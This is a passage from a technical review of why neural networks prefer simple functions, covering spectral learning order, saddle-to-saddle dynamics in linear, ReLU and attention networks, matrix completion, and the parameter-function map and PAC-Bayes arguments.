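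Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations*, solved a similar network exactly for power-law data. The variance of the inputs in the i-th direction falls as 1/iᵅ, and the strength of the target in that direction falls as 1/iᵝ. In the kernel regime, the variances of the network's hidden features keep the inputs' exponent α throughout training. In the feature-learning regime, the exponent rises toward 3α + β while the network is learning a group of modes. It then settles at α + β if one layer does most of the learning, or at α + β/2 if both layers do. With α = β = 1, the exponent rises from 1 toward 4 and then falls to 2 or 1.5.

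The hidden features therefore end up more concentrated in a few directions than the data were, because of the target. This favours the idea of a bias toward low dimension more than the idea that the data's spectrum explains it. The weakest modes keep their original exponent, and the solution requires the input and target directions to coincide. Nakamuta and Teramae also saw the exponent change from α to α + β in simulations of a nonlinear network, again with synthetic data.

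A nonlinear model can have the same order of learning even without a hidden layer. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) analysed phase retrieval, where a model must recover the coefficients of a linear function from its squared values. Two numbers describe the whole course of training when all input directions have equal variance, but no finite set of such numbers is enough when the variances follow a power law. This is a more extreme version of the bending paths in linear regression.

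Training on the power-law inputs has three phases. The model first finds a weak correlation with the true coefficients, and does so faster when the spectrum is steeper. It then improves until its loss is small, which takes much longer than with equal variances. The average error in the coefficients hardly changes during these two phases, because most coefficients belong to low-variance directions that have little effect on the loss. The model learns those coefficients only in the last phase, and the number learned grows as time to the power 1/a, just as in linear regression with the same spectrum. A model can therefore predict almost perfectly after learning only a small minority of the coefficients. Braun and colleagues proved this for gradient descent with unlimited data and a random target that favours no direction, so the earlier reservation about convenient targets applies here too.

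A correlation matrix does not capture all the structure in an image. If an image is written as a sum of waves, their amplitudes determine the correlations between pixels, and therefore the data's spectrum, while their phases (how the waves line up) determine where the edges are. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) analyses inputs whose useful information is in the phases, and finds that a network can learn this information faster when the amplitudes follow a power law.

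For larger networks, the neural tangent kernel usually takes too much computation to construct. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using spectral position, which is the average size of the kernel eigenvalues that are currently reducing the loss, as a share of the sum of all the eigenvalues. If all the remaining error lay in a mode whose eigenvalue was 40% of that sum, the spectral position would be 0.4. It can be calculated from the gradients for individual examples, without constructing the kernel.

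The team measured spectral position in Llama 2-style language models trained on short stories, in similar models that predicted image pixels, and in vision transformers that classified images. It fell during training, by orders of magnitude in the Llama models, as one would expect if networks learn strong modes first and weaker ones later. This extends the ordering from the residual equation to modern architectures whose features change. However, spectral position is a single average, so it cannot show how many modes a network has learned, and the kernel itself was changing during the measurements.

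The same experiments are hard to reconcile with a stronger version of the view, in which networks do well because they stay in the dominant modes. On these tasks, larger models had lower losses and got further into the tail of the spectrum, while smaller ones levelled off earlier. Feature learning seemed to help. In models that trained all their layers, the overall size of the kernel grew as learning moved into the weak modes, which offset about a factor of ten of the slowdown in learning. The kernel's size stayed constant in models with frozen random features.

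## The view that networks add complexity one step at a time

Whitening, a common preprocessing step, rescales the inputs so that every direction has the same variance. This flattens the spectrum, so linear regression on whitened data learns all modes at the same rate. But a linear network with a hidden layer and small initial weights can learn some modes long before others, even on whitened data. The second view of simplicity bias, that networks add complexity step by step and pause near saddles, generalises from this case.

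### An exact solution for two layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning dynamics of a two-layer linear network, y = W₂W₁x, with whitened inputs. In this case, the training data affect learning only through the input-target correlation matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are associated.

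Suppose that both weight matrices start out aligned with these modes. The network's strength in a mode is then a = vw, where v is a weight in the first layer and w is one in the second. With small steps, gradient descent follows

dv/dt = w(s − a) and dw/dt = v(s − a)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so two tiny weights grow slowly even though the error s − a is at its largest. If v and w start equal, the strength obeys

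da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing toward a fixed limit. The strength follows an S-shaped curve: it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, then levels off at s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half of s at time

(1/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

An example is a task with two inputs and two targets, in which each target has a correlation of 2 with its own input and 1 with the other. The modes are the sum of the inputs, with s = 3, and their difference, with s = 1. If both modes start at strength a₀ = 0.001, they reach half their final strength at t = 1.33 and t = 3.45. At t = 2 the strengths are 2.95 and 0.05, so the network's map is close to rank one and returns about 1.5 times the sum of the inputs for both targets.

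A linear model with no hidden layer would reach half strength in both modes at t = 0.69. If it starts from zero, its map is always a scaled-down copy of the final one, so it never passes through a simpler solution. The hidden layer therefore adds a preference that linear regression lacks, and the order of learning depends on the relation between inputs and targets rather than on the inputs alone.

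The pauses occur near saddles. When all weights are zero, the gradient vanishes because the growth of each layer's weights depends on the other layer's weights. The gradient vanishes again when the network has fully learned the first mode and has exactly zero strength in the second. Any trace of the second mode then grows, slowly at first, until the loss drops again. Saxe and colleagues note that every local minimum of this network's loss is global. A network with a single hidden unit would end at the best rank-one fit, but a wider one goes on to learn the second mode.

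Learning one step at a time requires small initial weights. With a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned only 4% of the weaker mode by the time it has learned 95% of the stronger one. With a₀ = 0.1, that figure is 48%, and the map is never close to rank one during training.

The exact solution also depends on the aligned start, which ordinary random initialisation does not provide. Saxe and colleagues tested the formula without it by simulating networks with small random weights, on 32 inputs whose 1,000 target features came from a branching tree of categories. The formula was a reasonable approximation for these networks and for a nonlinear network with tanh units on the same task. They expected the nonlinear result to depend on the problem.

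Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, derive much of the alignment instead of assuming it. They start with one layer at zero and the other at small random weights with perpendicular columns. Training then has two phases. First, the network's singular directions turn toward those of the target while the loss stays constant. The singular values then grow, largest first, and a mode of strength s appears at a time of about ln(1/ρ)/(2s), where ρ sets the initial scale. The 2013 formula has the same dependence on s.

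Martin and colleagues also let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, so that the target has a continuous range of singular values. The network then learns these from largest to smallest without separate steps, and the loss falls smoothly once learning is under way. Steps in the loss curve are therefore one possible sign of this kind of bias, but a smooth curve is not evidence against it.

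A network can also learn while its loss is flat. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) examines linear networks with three or more layers as the initial weights shrink toward zero. While the outputs of these networks are still tiny, they can develop a component along the full target, not just its strongest mode. A classifier only has to give the right label the largest output, so it can be correct on the whole task before the loss has changed noticeably. For classification, the order of events in the loss can therefore differ from the order in which the network learns to label inputs correctly.

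### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The argument so far concerns linear functions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend it in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if the architecture could express it with few units. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across an image) or an attention head (the transformer component that combines information from different positions).

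Their first theorem is that every point where training could stop in a narrow network also exists in a wider one. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best fit. A second unit can be added without changing the function, for instance by copying the first and splitting its outgoing weight between the two. The gradient is still zero at the new point. Adding a unit with zero weights also works if zero weights make a unit inactive. For ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the new unit's weights can also be a multiple of the old one's. For linear units, they can be any combination of the existing weights.

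In a wider network, such a point may be a saddle, because the extra unit can allow the loss to fall further. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is always a saddle in deep linear networks and, under mild conditions, in other architectures. If it were not a saddle, it could be a local minimum, where training would stop.

A further theorem describes how training can move between these points. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps), and the network continues to act as if it had one unit fewer. Similarly, inactive units stay inactive, ReLU units with proportional weights keep them proportional, and linear units with linearly dependent weights keep them dependent. Each of these relations reduces the number of effective units and defines an invariant manifold,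 a set of weight settings that training never leaves after landing exactly on it. A small push away from a saddle with h effective units can put the network on a manifold with h + 1, and training then leads to a resting point with at most h + 1 effective units.

Both theorems hold for any training set and for both deep and shallow networks. They describe paths that training could take, but do not establish whether training follows them. Random initial weights are never exactly on an invariant manifold, so the account also needs to explain why training would come close to one.

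Which functions count as simple depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the number of effective units is the rank of the map. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each unit adds a kink to an otherwise straight function, so simple functions have few kinks. In convolutional layers the units are kernels, and in attention layers they are heads. For fully connected networks, a function with h effective hidden units depends on at most h input directions, but a function of few directions can require many units. For example, sin(50x₁) depends on one input direction but oscillates so rapidly that approximating it takes many kinks, so it would count as complicated if training adds kinks one at a time.

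### What separates the steps

In two-layer linear networks, the data bring training close to the manifolds. While the weights are tiny, the network's outputs are negligible and the error equals the target. The weights along mode k then grow as exp(sₖt). If they start at a scale of ε, the strongest mode takes a time of ln(1/ε)/s₁ to reach a size of about 1. The weights along the second mode have by then grown to about

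ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

Zhang and colleagues prove this in their fourth theorem. With ε = 0.01, the leftover is about 0.05 if the second singular value is a third of the first, and 0.63 if it is nine tenths of the first. The map is a product of two layers, so its unwanted part is roughly the square of the leftover, or 0.002 and 0.40. The network is therefore very nearly rank one in the first case but far from it in the second. Getting the leftover down to 0.05 in the second case would require initial weights of about 10⁻¹³.

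The formula gives only an order of magnitude. The proof covers the simplified equations that hold near zero, and these become inaccurate just as the strongest mode reaches full size. Zhang and colleagues argue informally that the network then approaches the rank-one saddle, and that the same process repeats there with the remaining modes.

Their experiments on MNIST are consistent with this view. They trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to distinguish pairs of digits. The loss dropped abruptly twice, each time as one singular value of the first weight matrix grew. The plateau between the drops was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. In the linear case, the singular value that governs this plateau is 1.38 for threes and fives but 3.90 for zeros and ones. However, the target has only two outputs, so a linear network never needs a rank above two. The initial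 weights also had a standard deviation of one millionth, far below normal practice.

Some architectures separate the steps in another way. In linear self-attention (attention without its usual softmax normalisation) and in networks with quadratic units, the training equations near zero are quadratic in the weights. The simplest such equation is dv/dt = v², under which larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.005, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller is still just under 0.01. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the smaller would have reached 0.5. The unit that starts ahead therefore becomes active while the others remain near zero.

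Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on a task with three modes of equal strength. The linear network went straight from the zero function to the full solution without a plateau, while linear self-attention still learned in steps. Adding hidden units to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, but adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest initial values lie closer together when there are more heads. Steps due to the data give low-rank weights spread over many units, while steps due to the initialisation give sparse weights, with a few active units and many nearly idle ones.

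This distinction matters for the dispute about where the bias comes from. In linear networks, the steps depend on the spread of the singular values of the input-target correlation, so the data are a large part of the explanation. In quadratic networks and linear attention, steps can occur without this spread. The data still affect the length of the steps but are not the only thing that separates them.

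In *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) prove a theorem that takes the second mechanism further. They study a model that adds up simple components to reproduce a tensor, an array of numbers with three or more indices. They assume that the target consists of perpendicular parts, and let the initial weights shrink to zero. Each possible pairing of a model component with a part of the target takes a different time to form, depending on the initial weights and the strength of that part. The fastest pairing forms first. Its component and part are then unavailable to other pairings, and the fastest remaining pairing forms next. The loss therefore falls in steps as the model learns one part at a time, even if all parts are equally strong.

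The order of learning then depends partly on chance. If the model has fewer components than the target has parts, it may not end up with the strongest ones, whereas a narrow linear network ends at the best approximation to the target that its rank allows. Learning one piece at a time therefore doesn't guarantee learning the most important pieces first. Clean steps also take a long time to appear. With three indices, halving the initial scale doubles the waiting time, while in a two-layer linear network it only adds a constant.

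The theorem covers one well-known task, addition modulo p, when the model's weights are complex numbers. The target consists of p equally strong waves of different frequencies, and each wave the model learns removes 1/p of the initial loss. The model sees all p² sums during training, so this result does not show that learning in steps helps with new inputs.

### Deep ReLU networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) examines how a deep network leaves the saddle at zero. Near zero, doubling all the weights of a network with L layers multiplies its output by 2ᴸ, so in a deep network the direction of the weights changes much faster than their size. The weights first turn toward an escape direction, along which gradient descent makes them larger without turning them further, and then grow rapidly. The escape direction with the highest speed is called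 optimal.

Their main theorem says that the weight matrices of the optimal direction come closer to rank one in deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that does not belong to the largest one is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c)

where c is a constant that depends on the data and on the escape speed. The effect of the ReLU also fades with depth, so the later layers act almost linearly.

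The bound is informative only for very deep networks. A share can never exceed 1, and the bound falls below 1 only for layers beyond 81c², so with c = 1 it is uninformative for the first 81 layers. The theorem establishes a trend with depth, but doesn't account for what happens in networks of ordinary size.

The early layers can have a higher rank. In one small example, a three-layer network is trained on eight points evenly spaced on a circle, with labels alternating between +1 and −1. The fastest direction in which every matrix has rank one has a speed of 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5. In experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. Along it, the network computes a multiple of max(|x₁| − |x₂|, 0). This function depends on two input directions, but only one number passes through the second hidden layer.

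Bantzis and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called bottleneck rank. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k for which f(x) = h(g(x)), where g returns k numbers and both g and h are piecewise linear. It resembles the number of input directions, except that g does not have to be linear. It never exceeds the number of input directions, and in the example it is 1 while the number of input directions is 2.

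This flexibility makes the measure weak in some settings. Any piecewise linear function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most 1, because g can be the function itself and h can leave its result unchanged. A classifier with ten outputs can't have a bottleneck rank above ten, however irregular the boundaries between its classes. A low rank means that the output can be computed from a few intermediate numbers, but it doesn't limit how complicated those numbers are as functions of the input.

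The evidence for repeated steps in deep ReLU networks comes mainly from experiments. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights and saw two saddles. After the first escape, each weight matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second appeared toward the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network, which suggests that depth matters as well as initial scale.

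They prove results only up to the first escape. They conjecture that wide networks find the optimal direction, that the nearly rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle, and that the bottleneck rank then rises step by step. The first conjecture warrants caution because finding the optimal direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks. In the worst case, a network might need exponentially many neurons to find it.

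### Matrix factorisation, rank and norms

The link between learning in steps and an implicit bias is clearest in matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix, such as the ratings that viewers have not yet given to films. A standard method writes the matrix as a product of two or more factors and trains them by gradient descent on the known entries. When every entry is known, this is the same problem as training a linear network on whitened inputs.

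Suppose a two-by-two matrix has a first row of 1 and 2 and a second row of 2 and an unknown number. Any value fits the known entries. If training reaches a rank-one fit before anything more complicated, it stops there because the loss is zero, and the rank-one fit makes the missing entry 4. A method that minimised the trace norm (the sum of the singular values) would choose 1, giving a matrix of rank two.

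Experiments support the step-by-step account. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) compares matrix factorisation with a mirror flow, a related method that measures distances between matrices differently. Both raised the rank in successive steps when they started near zero, so gradual growth in rank is not limited to factorised models. However, the two methods could differ in which saddles they visited, the order in which they learned the eigenvalues and how fast they learned.

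Neyshabur and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a norm was a better guide than rank. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case where the two move in opposite directions. The matrix is again two by two, with off-diagonal entries of 1, a bottom-right entry of 0, and a missing top-left entry x. Every norm is small if x is near 0.

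The argument uses the determinant of the product matrix, which is x times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the off-diagonal entries. Under gradient flow from a suitably balanced start, this determinant keeps its sign. Suppose it starts positive. Then x times the bottom-right entry must stay greater than the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1 as the fit improves. Because the bottom-right entry approaches 0, x must grow without limit as the loss goes to zero.

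Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, while the matrix approaches rank one in relative terms. At x = 0 both singular values are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the smaller one's share of their sum has fallen from 50% to 1%. The strict rank stays at 2, but the effective rank, which gives little weight to small singular values, falls.

A preference for low effective rank can explain this case, but no account on which gradient descent always minimises some norm can. However, the case arises only when the determinant is positive at the start, which happens about half the time with random weights, and when no rank-one matrix can match the known entries exactly. The bias also does not seem useful here, as there is no obvious reason to predict an enormous number for the missing entry.

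### When the steps disappear

Large random initial weights remove the steps because they start the network far from the manifolds where it would act like a narrower network. As Zhang and colleagues increased the initial scale, the plateaus became shorter and training passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales the networks still learned roughly in order of complexity, so the steps disappear gradually.

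In the kernel regime, training encounters no saddles, and the loss falls from the start, quickly at first and then more slowly. The network still learns its modes in order of the kernel's eigenvalues, but it does not build up its rank or number of active units in stages.

The size of the initial weights does not by itself determine how a network learns. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small random disturbance added. The loss dropped immediately and then went through plateaus. When the initial rank already matched the task, the loss fell smoothly and the network still ended with low-rank weights. A smooth loss curve therefore does not prove that a network is in the kernel regime.

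The choice of unit can also disrupt the sequence of steps. A tanh unit is almost linear near zero, so a two-layer tanh network begins with nearly rank-one weights, as a linear network does. Once the weights are larger, training no longer preserves this relation between the units' weights, and the theory no longer predicts what happens. In linear networks with a single output there is only one step, because one hidden unit can express every function the network can compute.

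Proofs of the entire sequence exist for only a few models. Zhang and colleagues list diagonal linear networks in the limit of small initial weights, and fully connected linear networks with whitened inputs and an aligned start. The tensor theorem covers another case. For deeper networks generally, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full sequence as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues saw steps in simulations of several deep architectures, including a small linear transformer, but their analysis of the dynamics covers only two layers. It is also unclear which layers of a deep network would gain a unit at each step. With skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, a network might add complexity by bringing whole layers into use. In simulations of four-layer networks, the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others learned, and the network then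 behaved like a shallower one.

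## The view that the bias comes from the architecture

A network with random weights computes a function even before training. If nearly all random settings of the weights give simple functions, a training method that merely found some setting that fits the data would usually find a simple function. On this view, the preference for simplicity comes from how the architecture turns weights into functions, and gradient descent needs to add little.

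### The parameter-function map

The view got its name and its main argument from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives each function f a probability P(f), which researchers call the prior. Discarding the settings that don't fit the training data leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining functions unchanged, so if random sampling was a million times as likely to produce one of them as another before training, it still is afterwards.

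To argue that the likely functions are simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound from algorithmic information theory. If a map turns random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output x satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

where K(x) approximates the description length of x, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. The idea behind such bounds is that anyone who can describe the map can list its outputs from most to least likely and identify x by its place in the list. An output with probability P is at most 1/P places down, and writing that number takes about log₂(1/P) bits. A likely output therefore has a short description, provided that the map itself is simple. Neural networks meet this condition, because a recipe for filling in the weights and evaluating the network is much shorter than a table of a typical function's values.

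The bound limits the probability of complex functions but doesn't make simple ones likely. It holds even for a map with no bias. If all 2¹²⁸ strings of 128 bits were equally likely, each would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸, which is below 2⁻ᴷ for any string with a description shorter than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't prove a map is biased. Random draws typically give outputs close to the bound, according to a further result, but individual simple functions can still be very rare. Parity, which indicates whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short description, yet Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, treats it as a special case on which networks generalise badly.

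The evidence for an actual bias is therefore experimental. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. The team drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

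They measured complexity with a version of the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which works through a string and adds an entry to a dictionary for each new pattern. The complexity is the number of entries, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. The two constant functions have a complexity of 7 by definition. This measure is only a stand-in for description length, and its value can change if the 128 inputs are listed in a different order. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean formula, gave similar results.

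All the frequent functions had low complexity. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function appearing in about 1/(89r) of the draws. The most common function thus has a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal a range of at most ten orders.

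### From the prior to generalisation

A simple prior helps only if the function to be learned is also simple. A PAC-Bayes theorem makes this precise for a method that samples at random among the functions that fit m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

where P(U) is the probability that random weights give all the training labels correctly. If that probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for 10,000 images, the error is at most 9.6% with 95% confidence. If every labelling were equally likely, P(U) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be 50%, no better than guessing. Tiny probabilities can therefore still guarantee good generalisation, as long as they are much larger than those of random labels.

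Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for image datasets reduced to two classes. With 10,000 training images, a convolutional network had a test error of 2.3% on MNIST, where the bound was 13.4%, and 32.0% on CIFAR-10, where the bound was 48.5%. Both the errors and the bounds rose as the team randomised more of the labels.

These numbers depend on two approximations. One is that SGD chooses among weights that fit the training data roughly as random sampling would. The other is that a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that an infinitely wide random network would have, gives the right value for P(U). For a network with hidden layers of 784 units, the Gaussian process closely matched direct counts, but the comparison covered the labels of only ten images.

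The result also depends on the assumed spread of the weights. The team measured the variance of the weights after SGD training and found that it was about a tenth of what they had assumed. Using the measured value pushed the bounds above 50%. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling does. If so, the architecture could still explain much of the bias, but the bound would no longer demonstrate it.

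### Comparing SGD with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested the first approximation on larger networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and recorded its labels on 100 new images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of those labels, and the team treated each as a function. They repeated the training a million times from different initial weights, then drew a million functions from a Gaussian process fitted to the same training data.

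The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. For most of these functions, the two frequencies were within a factor of ten of each other. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so SGD did not generalise better than random sampling. The correlations were also strong for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD.

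Part of this agreement follows from accuracy alone, because two methods that each mislabel fewer than two images in a hundred will often produce the same labels. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the agreement, though still informative, largely means that the same images are difficult for both methods. They then compared SGD with a neural tangent kernel, the infinite-width theory of gradient descent. The functions that the kernel failed to find accounted for 34% of the SGD runs, so random sampling predicted the results of SGD better than the kernel did.

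The comparison did not sample the weights of a real network. Its method for estimating the results of random sampling is exact only for infinitely wide layers, and the team deliberately used wide ones. Mingard's thesis concludes that SGD approximates random sampling in wide networks. It also examines how this approximation fails when features change, where the step-by-step account of training is most relevant. A direct test would draw random weights until some fit the training data, which is practical only for small problems.

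### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simple priors and good generalisation could have some other cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by changing the prior while keeping the architecture the same. In networks of tanh units, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer if the random weights are large enough. Yang and Salman had shown earlier that the simplicity bias weakens in this chaotic regime. The 2023 preprint of the Occam's razor paper includes a proof that all functions are equally likely in the fully chaotic limit.

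The researchers used a ten-layer tanh network on the same seven binary inputs and raised the scale of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. The networks with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than those with σ_w = 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

The chaotic networks still favoured simple functions. For σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. If α = 0.8, functions of complexity 100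 are together about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 50, even though each one is much less likely. For σ_w = 1, the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat.

Mingard and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict the complexity of the functions a network learns. A function with error rate ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For each level of complexity, they multiplied this probability for the most accurate functions by the prior probability of that level. The products closely matched the complexities that SGD-trained networks reached, for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. In fully connected tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and more layers also led to worse generalisation.

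This is the best evidence for the architectural view, because it comes from an intervention and a quantitative prediction. But σ_w sets the starting point of training as well as the prior. Large initial weights also keep a network away from the saddles where it would act like a smaller network, so the step-by-step account predicts some of the same damage. The prediction still supports the architectural view, since it uses no information about the path of training, but it concerns only complexity on a very small task. ReLU networks would allow a cleaner comparison, because their prior hardly changes with σ_w while their starting point does. Mingard and colleagues also allow for other biases, and expect feature learning to help explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large data sets.

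### Depth and low rank

The architecture can also affect rank, which, unlike description length, is a measure of dimension. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that in deeper networks, a larger share of the weight space produces embeddings (the outputs of the last hidden layer) of low effective rank.

Their effective rank is the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one:

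ρ = −Σ σ̄ᵢ ln σ̄ᵢ

Raising e to the power ρ gives a count, which is 4 for four equal singular values and about 1.4 for the values 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Huh and colleagues applied this measure to the table of similarities between the embeddings of different inputs. In 4,096 random networks at each depth from 1 to 16 layers, deeper networks had lower effective ranks, with or without ReLU units. They also proved that, in the limit of infinite width, adding layers to a linear network with normally distributed weights never raises the effective rank of the overall map.

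The pattern remained after training. Among networks that reached zero training error on the same task, the deeper ones had embeddings of lower rank. In linear networks, which can compute the same functions at any depth, the pattern held for several gradient methods and for an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. This suggests that gradient descent is not the only cause. Random search also showed the pattern, but the best of its 100,000 networks did not fully fit the data.

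Huh and colleagues also started networks of every depth from similar low-rank weights, and the shallower ones still ended with higher-rank embeddings. They attribute this to the share of weight space that low-rank solutions occupy. The difference could equally come from the training dynamics, since depth changes the path that gradient descent takes even when the networks can represent the same functions and start from the same one.

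A bias toward low rank can hurt or help, depending on the target. Very deep ReLU networks failed to fit high-rank linear functions that shallow networks fitted perfectly, despite a wide search over training settings. But when Huh and colleagues replaced each linear part of an image classifier with a product of four matrices, which adds depth without changing the functions the network can represent, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, doubling the layers in this way raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the eight-layer AlexNet but only 0.4 for an 18-layer network, and did not help a 34-layer one.

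Low rank itself may not cause the improvement. A direct penalty on effective rank left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 86.9% and raised CIFAR-100 accuracy only to 57.2%. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to embeddings and do not say that the functions are simple.

In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) explain how depth alone can produce low effective rank. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, it is a product of weight matrices with a gate after each hidden layer that sets the rows of inactive units to zero. Haas and colleagues prove that for L random layers of fixed width, the i-th singular value behaves like exp(γᵢL) when L is large, with γ₁ > γ₂ > γ₃ and so on. The ratios between singular values therefore grow exponentially with depth, even without data or training.

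The effect is slow in wide networks. According to the formula for γᵢ, if half the units are active, the ratio between the two largest singular values doubles about every 42 layers at width 64, and about every 690 layers at width 1,000. Values further apart in the order separate faster. At width 64, the ratio between the first and fifteenth grows by a factor of about 20 in ten layers. At ordinary widths, depth therefore tends to produce a gradual decline in the singular values rather than a single dominant direction.

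Separation may also change how the network learns. Haas and colleagues prove that when the singular values are far enough apart, the main directions of successive parts of the product line up. If they stay aligned during training, each singular value s grows at a rate proportional to s^(2−2/L), for a given gradient of the loss with respect to s. A value of 0.1 then grows ten times more slowly than a value of 1 in a two-layer network, and 63 times more slowly in a ten-layer one. This resembles the dynamics of deep linear networks, so the biases from the architecture and from the training steps can reinforce each other. But Haas and colleagues don't combine their theorems into a proof about training. They also keep the gates fixed, whereas in a real network the gates depend on the input and change with the weights.

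Having a low-rank Jacobian is also a weaker condition than depending on few input directions. For example, the sum of the squares of a thousand inputs has only one output, so its Jacobian has rank one everywhere except at the origin. But the direction in which the function is sensitive changes from point to point, and the function depends on all thousand directions.

### Which architectures, and which directions

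If the bias comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change it. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) evaluated random networks with two inputs on a grid of points, so that each function became a greyscale picture. They measured each picture's average frequency, its compressibility and the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and the three measures agreed closely.

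ReLU networks produced simple pictures at every depth from one to six layers and with weights up to ten times their usual size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual (skip) connections kept complexity low for every type of unit, while multiplying units' outputs together raised it. Width had no effect on complexity. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity is a property of popular components and not of neural networks in general.

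They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by making its weights the coefficients of a sum of waves. With random weights, it produced pictures like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless on new inputs. In another experiment, they took an architecture that favours simple functions and started training from weights that computed a complex one. The trained network was still not complex, which suggests that the architecture influences the result beyond its effect on the initial function.

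These experiments used only two inputs, so they can't show whether random networks favour functions of few input directions. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, trained networks to separate two classes that form concentric circles in one plane of a high-dimensional space, with pure noise in every other direction. The boundary is smooth and depends on only two input directions. Fully connected networks learned it however the plane was oriented. ResNet18, a much larger image classifier with convolutions and residual connections, seldom generalised when the plane was randomly oriented.

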